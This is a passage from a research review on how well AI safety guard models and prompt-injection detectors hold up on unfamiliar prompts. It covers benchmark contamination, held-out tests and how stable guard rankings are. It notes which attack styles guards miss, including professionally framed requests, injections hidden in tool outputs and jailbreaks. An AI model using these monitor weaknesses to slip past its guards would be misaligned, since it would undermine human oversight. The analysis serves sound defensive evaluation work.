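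The researchers then had GPT-4o paraphrase the harmless versions so that they no longer followed the original phrasing. The probes now correctly labelled 83% to 100% of them as harmless. This is good evidence that phrasing strongly affected the verdicts. It would be stronger with results for harmful requests paraphrased in the same way, because a probe that labels anything unfamiliar as harmless would also do well on this test.

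Other results in the paper suggest that these probes let through much of what was unfamiliar. Their accuracy was above 98% on data from the sources they were trained on, but when trained on a harmful dataset other than AdvBench, they caught between 0.4% and 43.4% of AdvBench. A simple classifier that counts words and short phrases reached 84% to 100% on familiar sources, so a high score there doesn't require understanding what the text means.

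Wang and colleagues asked three of the language models directly whether messages from AdvBench, HarmBench and two harmless datasets were safe, and the models were right at least 96.5% of the time. The probes therefore probably failed because of how they were trained, rather than because the models couldn't tell harmful messages from harmless ones. But each label in the training data came from only one source, so the probes only needed to learn to recognise the source. Fomin's mix of 18 datasets is closer than this setup to how developers train guards.

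### Do these results apply to guard models?

Fomin and Wang's team both trained simple probes, and finished guard models may behave differently. Fomin's data also consists mainly of prompt attacks. Less than 2% of its harmful messages come from AdvBench and HarmBench, the two sets of plainly harmful requests. On those two sets, Llama Guard 3 caught 97.4% of the requests and Fomin's probe caught 63.9%, both at a false positive rate of 3%. The probe did better on jailbreaks and on injections hidden in emails and documents.

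Some evidence comes from released detectors. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) examined PIGuard, a prompt injection detector whose developers published its training data. That data contains 53 of the 62 attack instructions in InjecAgent, but only as short prompts. Liu inserted all 62 into product names in a simulated shop's database, so they would appear in the tool outputs an AI agent reads. With the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless outputs, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs containing attacks from its training data and 55.8% of those containing the other nine attacks.

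Training on the attacks did not visibly improve detection when they appeared in an unfamiliar kind of text, though Liu had only nine unseen attacks for comparison and could have missed a modest benefit. PIGuard had also trained on complete emails, tables and code answers from another benchmark, BIPIA. On BIPIA, it caught 95.1% of attacks at the same false positive rate, although none of those attacks were in its training data. The form of the input seems to have mattered more than the attack itself.

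Leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) testing can be too easy or too hard. If the training data still includes a dataset much like the one left out, the test will understate the drop on new data. When Fomin left out AdvBench and HarmBench together, recall on their requests fell to 44.6%, from 71.1% when each was left out alone. About a tenth of the messages in the study were also exact copies shared between harmless datasets, which made LODO slightly easier.

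LODO may instead overstate the drop if the datasets are more unusual than a company's real traffic. Later sections cover how released guards perform on newly written prompts and how a deployer could use LODO.

### Small classifiers that held up better

Zizzo, Cornacchia and colleagues at IBM (2025) obtained a more encouraging result in *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation*. They trained four small classifiers on 18 datasets and tested them on held-out prompts from those datasets and on nine new datasets, after removing duplicates. Three of the classifiers were language models (BERT, DeBERTa and GPT-2). The fourth was a random forest, which combines many decision trees and classifies a prompt only by which words it contains.

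The false positive rates in the table are calculated from the published recall, precision and item counts. The table includes Granite Guardian for comparison because the researchers used it as released, without training it on their 18 datasets.

| Classifier | AUROC, familiar → new | Recall, familiar → new | FPR, familiar → new |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.996 → 0.976 | 96.3% → 91.0% | 0.4% → 2.9% |
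| GPT-2 | 0.994 → 0.969 | 85.9% → 75.5% | 0.3% → 1.2% |
| BERT | 0.994 → 0.945 | 91.7% → 74.7% | 0.5% → 3.1% |
| Random forest | 0.990 → 0.951 | 61.8% → 39.6% | 0.1% → 0.0% |
| Granite Guardian 3.0 | Not reported | 91.6% → 94.4% | 1.9% → 5.2% |

DeBERTa's AUROC fell by only 2 points, compared with 8 or more for Fomin's probes, but the share of attacks it missed more than doubled and its false positive rate rose sevenfold. Its F1 fell from 0.97 to 0.67, partly because harmful prompts were much rarer in the new datasets (3.5% of items, down from 16%). With the original mix, the new error rates would give an F1 of about 0.88.

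Lost familiarity probably doesn't explain all of the extra false positives. Granite Guardian's false positive rate also rose, which suggests that the new harmless prompts were harder for any guard to classify. One of the new datasets contains prompts from Chatbot Arena. Zizzo and colleagues counted them as harmless, but real users wrote them and some may have been harmful.

The main difference from Fomin's study is probably the choice of new data. The unseen attacks in the IBM study were mostly role-play jailbreaks and plainly harmful requests. Its training data already included 652 jailbreaks from Reddit, Discord and other sites, as well as harmful requests from AdvBench. Fomin's datasets include attacks hidden in emails, code and tool outputs, which look very different from one another.

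The two studies roughly agree on similar material. The IBM study included Dolly among its new harmless datasets, and Fomin's Llama-3.1-8B probe flagged only 0.4% of Dolly when that dataset was left out of training. The same probe caught more than 90% of AdvBench.

The methods differ too. Zizzo and colleagues fine-tuned whole language models, which can adapt more than a set of weights on fixed activations. Fomin left out each dataset in turn, while Zizzo and colleagues used a single split with only 376 unseen harmful prompts. Eight of their nine new datasets contain only harmful or only harmless prompts, so a classifier could still separate most of them by a broad difference in style, such as long role-play scripts versus short questions. No study has run both kinds of classifier on the same split, so the effect of the method is unknown.

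Reporting each type of new data separately can make such results easier to compare. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) trains detectors on three public datasets and tests them on three unseen sets. One set pairs attacks with harmless prompts that use the vocabulary of attacks, which makes it much harder for a detector to succeed by recognising style.

Zizzo and colleagues conclude from their result that either public datasets already cover the range of jailbreaks well enough for small classifiers to compete with large guards, or the datasets are too narrow to show the large guards' advantage. Fomin's low scores on several other public datasets make the first explanation less likely.

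## How far do guard models fall on newly written prompts?

Some guard models do far worse on newly written prompts than on public ones. In the main comparison, the guard with the best public score fell from 91.0% accuracy to 33.8%. But for several other guards, most of the published drop comes from a change in the mix of harmful and harmless prompts. The remaining drops are weak evidence of contamination, because the new prompts were also subtler and some of their labels are debatable.

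### Ten guards on public and new prompts

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten downloadable guard models on 1,300 public prompts and 145 new ones. Most of the harmful public prompts are jailbreaks from two existing collections, and 100 are plain harmful requests from JailbreakBench. Most of the new prompts put a questionable request in a respectable setting, such as academic research or a company's security review. Others use emotional pressure, fiction or direct commands to ignore the rules.

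| Guard | Accuracy, public prompts | Accuracy, new prompts | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | −57.2 |
| WildGuard | 87.1% | 41.5% | −45.6 |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 64.8% | 24.1% | −40.6 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 66.2% | 27.6% | −38.6 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | −37.9 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | −27.8 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | −26.2 |
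| Llama Guard 3 1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | −9.9 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | −6.5 |

Young's table omits the tenth guard, a community version of Llama Guard that caught 4.5% of all the harmful prompts. The training data for Nvidia's Nemotron-Safety-8B overlap with Aegis 2.0, but neither part of this test uses Aegis.

Young concludes that benchmark scores may mislead because of contamination, and that buyers should judge guards mainly by how well they generalise.

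### How much of the drop comes from the mix of prompts?

Harmful prompts make up 62% of the public part and 93% of the new part, so the two accuracies are not comparable. A guard that flagged nothing would be right on 500 of the 1,300 public prompts (38.5%) and 10 of the 145 new ones (6.9%). Its accuracy would drop by almost 32 points even though it had learned nothing from any dataset.

These counts had to be reconstructed because the paper's dataset table does not add up. Its rows sum to 1,545 prompts, 610 of them harmless, but its listed totals are 1,445 and 510. A separate table of errors by category has 800 harmful public prompts and 510 harmless prompts in all. Ten of the harmless prompts are new, so 500 are public. Adding the 135 new harmful prompts gives a total of 1,445, and these counts reproduce every guard's published overall accuracy to within rounding.

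Recall on harmful prompts follows from the counts if each guard did equally well on harmless prompts in both parts. Llama Guard 3 8B was right on 97.3% of harmless prompts:

public recall = (1,300 × 0.511 − 500 × 0.973) / 800 = 178 / 800, or about 22%

new recall = (145 × 0.248 − 10 × 0.973) / 135 = 26 / 135, or about 19%

Its published drop of 26 points shrinks to about 3. The same calculation for all nine guards gives the following results.

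| Guard | Recall, public prompts | Recall, new prompts | Change in recall (points) | Published change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 90.9% | 29.5% | −61.4 | −57.2 |
| WildGuard | 84.2% | 37.8% | −46.4 | −45.6 |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 49.2% | 19.2% | −30.0 | −40.6 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 48.6% | 22.7% | −25.9 | −38.6 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 82.8% | 43.9% | −38.9 | −37.9 |
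| ShieldGemma 9B | 33.5% | 24.8% | −8.7 | −27.8 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 22.2% | 19.4% | −2.8 | −26.2 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 58.9% | 50.0% | −8.9 | −9.9 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 50.3% | 48.5% | −1.8 | −6.5 |

The assumption about harmless prompts matters little for the largest drops. However Qwen3Guard classified the ten new harmless prompts, its recall fell by 53 to 62 points. The evidence of any drop is weak for the four guards with drops under 9 points, because a recall near 50% on 135 prompts has a standard error of about 4 points.

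Llama Guard 3 8B already had low recall on the public prompts, because 700 of the 800 harmful ones are jailbreaks, so its recall could not fall much on new prompts. In Fomin's tests, Llama Guard caught only 28.9% of jailbreaks but nearly all plain harmful requests.

### Were the new prompts simply harder?

Error rates also vary widely among public prompts. Across Young's guards, they ranged from 9% to 28% on the JailbreakBench categories and were 55% and 57% on the two jailbreak collections, so the type of prompt can shift the error rate by 27 points or more even when all the prompts are public. On the five new categories with published rates, error rates ranged from 77% to 97%.

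Those five categories cover 105 of the new prompts. The other 40 include openly dangerous requests, blunt attempts to override instructions, messages from people in crisis and the ten harmless prompts. Guards gave the correct verdict only about 15% of the time in the five categories, but 37% of the time on the new prompts as a whole. These figures imply that they were right on roughly 75% to 90% of the other 40, a wide range because the two tables may cover slightly different sets of guards. Those 40 prompts were just as new, so novelty alone does not explain the guards' failures in the five categories, which were probably due to polite or professional framing.

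Young also identified 291 prompts that at least seven of the ten guards got wrong. Only 145 prompts in the study were new, so at least 146 of these hard cases were public.

Some labels are debatable too. The new prompts include a request for ordinary household safety information and a customer's plea for a late refund after a death in the family. Both seem to be labelled harmful, since the eight categories Young lists add up to 135 prompts, the same as the number labelled harmful. A shop's assistant may have to refuse the refund, but a general safety guard has no reason to flag the message. The annotators' close agreement (a kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance) shows that they applied the same standard, but the guards' developers may not share it.

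Wrong labels can't explain all of Qwen3Guard's drop, however. It caught about 40 of the 135 new prompts labelled harmful. Its recall would match the 91% it scored on public prompts only if 44 of the 135 were truly harmful and the other 91 were mislabelled. If a more plausible 45 were mislabelled, and Qwen3Guard had classified all 45 as safe, its recall would be only 40 / 90, or 44%.

The format of the instructions doesn't explain the drop either. Young ran five of the guards with seven prompt templates, and Qwen3Guard's overall accuracy varied by only one point. ShieldGemma 2B's ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%, so its drop is harder to interpret.

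The study's team wrote all the new prompts, and Young acknowledges that this may have favoured attacks they expected to work. An attacker would also choose attacks they expected to work, so the results are still useful to a company worried about such attacks. But prompts designed to get past guards will produce low scores whether or not the guards trained on the public prompts.

Young reports no search for the public prompts in any guard's training data. Such a search would be impossible for most of these guards, but WildGuard would be a good place to start because its training data are public and its recall fell by 46 points. In the paper's limitations, Young says that contamination "cannot be definitively proven" and that the gap could also come from a shift in the kind of prompt, overfitting to prompt styles or real differences in ability. This is more cautious than the abstract and fits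 the evidence better. The study shows that a guard can catch nine in ten harmful public prompts and still miss most requests that hide their purpose, but not how the guard came to do so well on the public prompts.

### Small gaps in weak guards

A small drop in accuracy on new prompts doesn't show that a guard works well, because a guard that flagged messages by tossing a coin would score about 50% on any set of prompts and show no drop. Young suggests that Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B or Llama Guard 3 1B may be better choices than Qwen3Guard where new attacks are likely, because their accuracy fell least. But Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B scored close to chance, with 56.2% on public prompts and 49.7% on new ones.

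Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B looks worse by this measure, with a published drop of 38 points. Yet it caught 44% of the harmful new prompts, against 49% and 50% for the two guards with the smallest drops, a difference that could be due to chance. It wrongly flagged 12% of harmless prompts, compared with 34% for Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B and 36% for Llama Guard 3 1B. A company that chose Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B despite its larger drop would get about the same protection against the new attacks, with far fewer false alarms.

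Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's results may not measure how well it recognizes harmful prompts. It classified 49.9% of harmful prompts correctly, and according to Young's error analysis it labeled only 12.5% as safe. It seems to have given no readable verdict on the remaining 38% or so, which the scoring counts as errors. Young found that in 11.1% of cases this guard replied to the prompt like a chatbot instead of classifying it, as Nemotron-Safety-8B did in 13.6% of cases. A deployer would need to fix such failures before the guard's accuracy meant much, perhaps by reading the probabilities of the two labels instead of the generated text.

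### A detector that fell from a perfect score to zero

*GuardNet* reports an even steeper fall for Protect AI's prompt injection detector (ProtectAI v2), from an F1 of 1.000 on one test to 0.000 on another. The detector's purpose explains this better than memorisation, which is the paper's explanation.

GuardNet's developers used a language model to generate the first test, which has 50 items, including harmless prompts, prompt injections and jailbreaks. The second test was JailbreakBench's 200 prompts, half of them plain harmful requests and half harmless. Protect AI's *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2* says that the model, ProtectAI v2, is designed to detect prompt injections and "does not detect jailbreak attacks". A plain harmful request contains no injection, so ProtectAI v2 is working as intended when it doesn't flag such a request.

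Fomin tested the same detector on several kinds of attack.

| Type of message | Share flagged by ProtectAI v2 |
|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 0.0% |
| Jailbreaks | 73.6% |
| Injections hidden in emails, code and other content | 8.0% |
| Attempts to extract a password | 100.0% |
| Harmless messages | 4.2% |

The detector again scored zero on plain requests, this time from AdvBench and HarmBench. It did much better on jailbreaks than its model card suggests, possibly because its training data include a public jailbreak collection. Its 8% score on hidden injections is a more serious failing, because its purpose is to find injections.

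Memorisation also doesn't easily explain the perfect score, because the 50 items were never public. GuardNet's developers suspect partial leakage because the language model may have reproduced well-known attacks. That is possible, but a test of 50 items is too small to establish much. A detector that is right 95% of the time would get all 50 right about once in 13 attempts.

The score of zero cannot be the highest F1 at any threshold, which is what *GuardNet* says it reports. A detector that flagged all 200 prompts would have an F1 of 0.67, so no detector's best score could be lower than that. The zero must come from a fixed threshold or a restricted search. ProtectAI v2's AUROC on the same prompts was 0.600, which is poor but better than guessing. The score of GuardNet's own detector also fell between the two tests, from 0.92 to 0.71, but for that drop the paper emphasises threshold calibration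 instead of memorisation.

Tests within the detector's intended scope show a much smaller loss. Protect AI reports an F1 of 99.9% on its evaluation data and 95.5% on 20,000 prompts from datasets it had not used for training. The added errors were mostly false alarms rather than missed attacks. Recall fell only from 99.9% to 99.7%, while precision fell from 99.9% to 91.6%, which implies that the false positive rate rose from about 0.1% to 9%.

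The security company Lakera keeps a private test of prompt injection detectors, called PINT, so that developers can't train on it. Its first version had 3,007 English inputs, including attacks, documents, real chat messages and harmless text that resembles an attack. According to Lakera, ProtectAI v2 scored 91.6% in June 2024. PINT is not a fully independent test, because some of its attacks come from public datasets and Lakera's own product leads the ranking with 98.1%. Still, a detector that had only memorised its training examples probably wouldn't score above 90%.

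### What would a clean experiment need?

New prompts would have to match the old ones in topic, difficulty and labelling rules to isolate the effect of familiarity. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) made this kind of comparison for arithmetic, using GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems commissioned to match the difficulty of GSM8K, the public test mentioned earlier. The worst models scored 8% lower on the new problems, while the leading models showed little sign of overfitting. The researchers kept GSM1k private at first so that it would not end up in training data.

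No published study seems to have built such a set for guard models. Pinneri and Louizos (2025) came closest in *Guarding the Meaning*. They had a language model reword chatbot replies, discarded versions that the model judged to have a different meaning, and gave the rest to six guards. Of the replies that a guard had confidently rated unsafe, between 36% and 75% had at least one rewording that changed the verdict to safe. Fewer than 1% of the confidently safe replies changed in the other direction.

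The high rates may rest on very few replies, since several equal simple fractions such as 5/14. Some rewordings may also have changed the meaning, because the same small language model wrote and checked them. More importantly, the study doesn't compare familiar text with unfamiliar text, so it shows that wording affects guards' output but not that guards do better on wording from a benchmark.

Pinneri and Louizos then trained the guards to give all versions of a reply the same score, which made them more consistent on ordinary rewordings. This helped only partly with styles missing from the training, such as legal language and pirate talk. With Llama Guard 3, the share of verdicts that changed fell from 58% to 37% for replies confidently rated unsafe, but rose from 6.5% to 10.0% for those confidently rated safe. Training a guard to be less sensitive to wording can therefore still fit it to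 particular kinds of rewording.

Fresh production traffic avoids familiar wording, but it doesn't provide a matched comparison with older prompts either. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) draws test sets for six new threats from real traffic, and none of the guards it tests had seen them. Those sets are well suited to testing whether a guard catches the new threats, but they can't isolate the effect of familiarity, because a low score could also mean that the new threats are harder than older ones.

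For a guard benchmark such as WildGuardTest, the meaning of a drop in score on new prompts would depend on who wrote them. If the original team wrote more prompts by the same method, a drop would point to test leakage, because the style and labelling rules would be unchanged. If new writers worked from the same topic list and rulebook, a drop would also include the loss of any advantage a model had from being fitted to the original team's style. In both cases, annotators should label old and new prompts together without knowing which are which.

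Newly written prompts may be slightly harder than the originals even when the writers are careful, so the experiment also needs a comparison guard that has not trained on the benchmark's source. Suppose the recall of a guard trained on that source falls from 90% to 80%, while the recall of the same model trained on other data falls from 82% to 79%. Then about 3 points of the first guard's drop probably come from harder prompts and about 7 from familiarity with the source. Leave-one-dataset-out tests can't separate these two effects, because a new dataset usually changes the topics and labels as well.

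The new set would also have to be larger than Young's. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in recall from 85% to 80% at the usual 5% significance level, each set needs about 900 harmful prompts. The new set would also need many harmless prompts, matched just as carefully, since ProtectAI v2's performance fell on unfamiliar data almost entirely because of false alarms.

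## Do rankings hold from one test to the next?

Guard rankings carry over only roughly from one test to another. Guards that do badly on one test usually do badly on others, but the order of the leading guards often changes. The order matters because inflated scores could still help a buyer choose a guard if they ranked the guards correctly. For example, if training on public data added ten points to every guard's score, the best guard would still come first.

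### Image classifiers kept their order

The best precedent comes from image recognition. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled pictures that researchers had used to compare image classifiers for almost ten years. They took new pictures from the original sources and followed the original labelling instructions. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet, but the models' ranking hardly changed. On CIFAR-10, the best model stayed first and the worst stayed last. On ImageNet, the models that had ranked first and fourth, 0.4 points apart on the original test, both scored 72.2% on the new pictures.

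The models that scored higher on the old tests also lost less on the new ones. Each extra point on the old test corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.1 on the new ImageNet test. If researchers had merely tuned newer models to the old pictures, those models' lead should have shrunk. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were slightly harder, but they couldn't rule out that years of reuse had inflated every model's score by about the same amount, which would also preserve the ranking.

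*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, which covers 120 Kaggle competitions, measures changes in scores but leaves out changes in rank, because entries with nearly equal scores can swap places by chance. It found that any overfitting among top entries typically accounted for less than one point of accuracy. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* cites this study as evidence that public rankings predict final ones, although the study did not examine rank changes.

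Ranks near the top can change considerably. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a Kaggle particle physics contest with almost 2,000 participants. The team that led the public leaderboard had adjusted its parameters semi-automatically to raise its public score, and it finished eighth. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) shows several other contests with large gaps between public and private scores.

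Some of the largest gaps in the 2019 study came from contests that didn't split their test data at random. One contest, on decoding brain recordings, split its test data by person. Moving a guard from a public dataset to a company's messages is more like a split by person than a random split.

### Why guards may gain unequally

Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how a harder test can lower every score without changing the order. Each classifier has one level of skill, *s*, and each test has an average difficulty, *μ*, and a spread of difficulty, *σ*:

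accuracy = Φ((*s* − *μ*) / √(*σ*² + 1))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a share between 0 and 1. A harder test has a higher *μ* for every classifier, so the more skilled one always stays ahead. They present this as an illustration, not the true explanation.

The model assumes that skill is the same on both tests. Image classifiers normally train on one fixed training set, so they all benefit from training on data from the same source as the test. Guards, however, train on different mixtures of public datasets. GuardReasoner trained on the training splits of four common tests and ThinkGuard on one, while IBM discloses none for Granite Guardian. In the model's terms, a guard trained on data from a test's source has extra skill on that test only.

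In the table's example, *σ* is 1, and *μ* is 0 on the old test and 0.7 on the new one. Guard B's training adds 0.7 to its skill on the old test.

| Guard | Accuracy, old test | Accuracy, new test |
|---|---|---|
| A (skill 2.0) | 92.1% | 82.1% |
| B (skill 1.5), not trained on the old test's source | 85.6% | 71.4% |
| B (skill 1.5), trained on the old test's source | 94.0% | 71.4% |

B trails on both tests without the extra training. The training puts B ahead on the old test, but it still trails by almost 11 points on the new one. The LR-Guard experiment described earlier produced similar reversals, with each of the three versions leading on the dataset it was trained on.

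Tests of general language models provide some evidence that unequal preparation causes such disagreements. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) ranked language models on two mathematics tests, GSM8K and MathQA, and got different orders. The two rankings agreed much better after every model received the same kind of preparation for each task. Nobody seems to have repeated this with released guard models.

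### GuardBench compared with two other tests

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree. It is 1 for identical orders, −1 for exactly opposite orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. For *n* guards without ties, with *d* the difference between a guard's two ranks:

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) / (*n* × (*n*² − 1))

Six guards appear both on the GuardBench leaderboard and among the ten that Young tested, mostly on jailbreaks.

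| Guard | GuardBench average F1 (rank) | Accuracy in Young's study (rank) | *d*² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 84.8 (1) | 55.5% (3) | 4 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 78.3 (2) | 48.4% (5) | 9 |
| Llama Guard | 72.7 (3) | 38.0% (6) | 9 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 71.2 (4) | 62.4% (1) | 9 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 70.9 (5) | 54.7% (4) | 1 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 70.8 (6) | 59.9% (2) | 16 |

The squared differences add up to 48, so the correlation is 1 − 288/210, or −0.37. Guards that ranked higher on GuardBench tended to rank lower in Young's test, but six guards are too few for a firm conclusion. If the two rankings were unrelated, chance would produce a correlation at least this far from zero about half the time. Young used a community version of the original Llama Guard, which may not match the one on GuardBench. Without that guard, the correlation is −0.30.

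Correlations based on only a few models can vanish as more are added. In *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), a study of safety tests for AI agents, two measures of safety had a rank correlation of −0.64 across seven models but +0.02 across 18.

The two tests also measure different things. GuardBench leaves out jailbreaks, which make up most of Young's harmful prompts, and Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B often failed to produce a readable verdict in Young's study. Comparing the public and new prompts within that study avoids differences in software and guard version. Across the nine guards with published results, the rank correlation between accuracy on the public prompts and accuracy on the new ones is only 0.10. It rises to 0.57 with the recall estimates from the previous section, which remove most of the effect of the different prompt mix. With nine guards, neither correlation can be distinguished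 from zero.

GuardBench's rankings hold up better in a larger comparison. Eleven of its guards match guards in *Poly-Guard* by name and size. *Poly-Guard* used language models to write unsafe messages that break rules from official safety policies, then to write safe counterparts. The guards' overall scores on GuardBench and their average F1 on Poly-Guard have a rank correlation of 0.74, and chance would produce one at least that high about once in 100 times. Granite Guardian models and the stricter of Nvidia's Aegis guards take the top three places on both.

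This agreement may arise partly because both GuardBench and Poly-Guard favor guards that flag readily. Poly-Guard's items are balanced between safe and unsafe, so a guard that flagged everything would have an F1 of about 0.67, higher than 13 of the 19 guards averaged.

### Aegis 2.0 compared with ToxicChat

Oblakov and colleagues ran fifteen guards on the same tests with the same software. The table compares F1 on prompts from Aegis 2.0 with F1 on ToxicChat's real user messages.

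| Guard | Aegis 2.0 prompts | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Safety-8B (test leakage on Aegis 2.0) | 0.87 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| YuFeng-XGuard 0.6B | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| Nemotron-3.5-Content-Safety | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Shieldstral-1.0-3B | 0.85 | 0.61 |
| YuFeng-XGuard 8B | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen-Smol | 0.85 | 0.44 |
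| SingGuard-2B | 0.84 | 0.54 |
| OpenGuardrails-Text-2510 | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| HiveTraceGuard-Pro | 0.82 | 0.51 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.76 | 0.30 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 0.73 | 0.18 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 0.71 | 0.26 |

How well the two tests agree depends on which guards are included. Pearson's correlation, which measures how closely the scores on the two tests follow a straight line, is high across all fifteen guards but disappears when Meta's three are left out.

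| Guards included | Pearson's correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| All fifteen | 0.89 | 0.47 |
| The twelve best on Aegis 2.0 | −0.02 | −0.06 |

Aegis 2.0 and ToxicChat rank Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard in the same order, but among the top twelve models, Aegis 2.0 scores are almost useless for predicting ToxicChat scores. Nvidia's leaked test items explain little of this, since dropping Nemotron-Safety-8B only moves Pearson's correlation among the leaders from −0.02 to 0.07.

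Restricted range explains part of the fall. Correlations shrink when the items being compared are similar, just as height predicts little about success within a professional basketball team. Among the twelve leaders, Aegis 2.0 scores have a standard deviation of 1.6 points, compared with 5.1 points for all fifteen. If *r* is the original correlation and *u* is the ratio of the two standard deviations (0.31), then the same straight-line relationship would give the smaller group a correlation of:

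*r* × *u* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*² × *u*²) = 0.52

The observed correlation is well below that. But with only twelve guards its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.58 to 0.56, so a moderate relationship is still possible.

Rounding affects the ranks more than it affects Pearson's correlation. On Aegis 2.0, four guards are tied at 0.85 and four at 0.86, and guards with the same rounded score may differ by almost a point. But the rounding error has a standard deviation of only about 0.3 points, which is small compared with the 1.6-point spread.

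The datasets also differ in prevalence and labelling rules. About 54% of the Aegis 2.0 prompts are harmful, compared with 7% of ToxicChat, so false alarms lower F1 much more on ToxicChat. Prevalence explains only part of the difference in rankings. For seven of the guards, Oblakov and colleagues also publish a score that combines the two error rates and doesn't depend on prevalence. The rank correlation on that score between ToxicChat and Aegis 2.0 (prompts and replies together) is −0.18. Their own guard misses about 21% of the harmful prompts in Aegis 2.0 and 58% of those in ToxicChat, which suggests that the two datasets label quite different messages as harmful.

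Labelling rules can even reverse a ranking. In another of the team's comparisons, five guards rank in exactly opposite order on ToxicChat and OpenAI's moderation set. Llama Guard 3 8B is first on OpenAI's set, with an F1 of 79.0, and last on ToxicChat, with 29.9. This is the most extreme pair among ten tests, so chance may be part of the reason. But *EXPGUARD* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) scored seven guards on the same two datasets, and the rankings were again negatively correlated, at −0.61.

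The two papers also report very different ToxicChat scores for WildGuard, 43.5 and 70.7, so the teams probably set up the test differently. A ranking that combines scores from several papers could therefore put guards in the wrong order even if every paper used the same dataset.

The broad gap between newer guards and Meta's older ones also appears on TRACE, where Wu and colleagues tested 18 guards. Those built on Alibaba's Qwen models generally beat guards of similar size built on Llama, Mistral or Gemma. Even this pattern has exceptions, such as the result on OpenAI's moderation set.

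### How much of a lead is noise?

Small leads can come from the choice of test items. A guard with a true accuracy of 89%, tested on 1,725 items (about the size of WildGuardTest), has a standard error of:

√(0.89 × 0.11 / 1,725) = 0.0075, or 0.75 points

Suppose 20 equally accurate guards take this test and their errors are independent. On average, the top score will be about 1.87 standard errors, or 1.4 points, above the true accuracy. The bottom score will be about as far below it, so the scores will typically span 2.8 points. On a fresh test, the guard that ranked first would have a 1 in 20 chance of ranking first again.

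A developer who publishes the best of 20 versions, as in the earlier example, can get up to the same bonus, and trying 100 versions would raise that limit to 1.9 points. A rival who submits only one version gets no bonus, so selection can change the rankings as well as the scores.

A test can also hide a real difference between guards. If one guard is truly one point better than another, it will score higher on a test of this size about 83% of the time, and two separate tests would rank the two in opposite orders 29% of the time. Comparisons on the same items are more reliable than these figures suggest, because real guards make many of the same mistakes.

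Small tests leave large uncertainties even with that correction. *OSGuard* (2026) used general chatbots as guards for AI agents that operate computers, and resampled the test items to estimate the uncertainty of each lead. Gemini 3 Pro led GPT 5.1 by 16.6 points, plus or minus 5.9, so it was clearly ahead. GPT 5.1 led Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 3.1 points, plus or minus 6.2, so their order could easily be reversed.

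Details of the scoring can also change rankings. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) ranks six chatbots by how often a language model judged their replies harmful, and repeats the ranking for each of 12 wordings of the judge's instructions. The safest and least safe chatbots almost never changed places, while those in the middle often did.

Oblakov and colleagues warn against reading much into close results in their own ranking of 35 guards. Their guard ranks third with an overall score of 0.7432, just ahead of one with 0.7420. When they retrained their guard with different random seeds, one of their internal measures varied by about 0.011, nine times that lead. The ranking also depends on which tests are included, since their guard falls to fifth without the three groups of tests that the team built.

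### Finance, law and medicine

A ranking on general safety tests may not hold in a specialised field. Poly-Guard covers eight domains, and four guards each lead at least one part of it. The table gives F1 scores for the six guards with the highest averages. LLM Guard here runs on GPT-4o.

| Guard | Social media messages | Finance | Law | Education | Code | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
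| LLM Guard | **76.8** | 85.9 | 71.0 | 62.9 | 49.0 | 83.9 |
| WildGuard | 76.0 | 86.5 | 76.4 | 69.4 | 55.0 | 80.2 |
| MD-Judge 2 | 73.7 | 76.9 | 65.6 | 77.9 | 56.5 | **89.1** |
| Aegis, stricter version | 73.3 | 75.4 | 52.1 | 67.6 | 63.5 | 85.6 |
| Granite Guardian 3B | 71.1 | **90.4** | **80.2** | **80.0** | 63.8 | 85.0 |
| Granite Guardian 5B | 69.5 | 85.0 | 66.8 | 75.8 | **64.0** | 87.7 |

The pattern from Aegis 2.0 and ToxicChat appears again. Across all 19 guards, the rank correlation between social media messages and finance is 0.92. The same six guards lead on both, but the correlation among those six is only 0.09. A law firm that chose the top guard on social media messages would pick LLM Guard, which scores nine points below Granite Guardian 3B on legal material.

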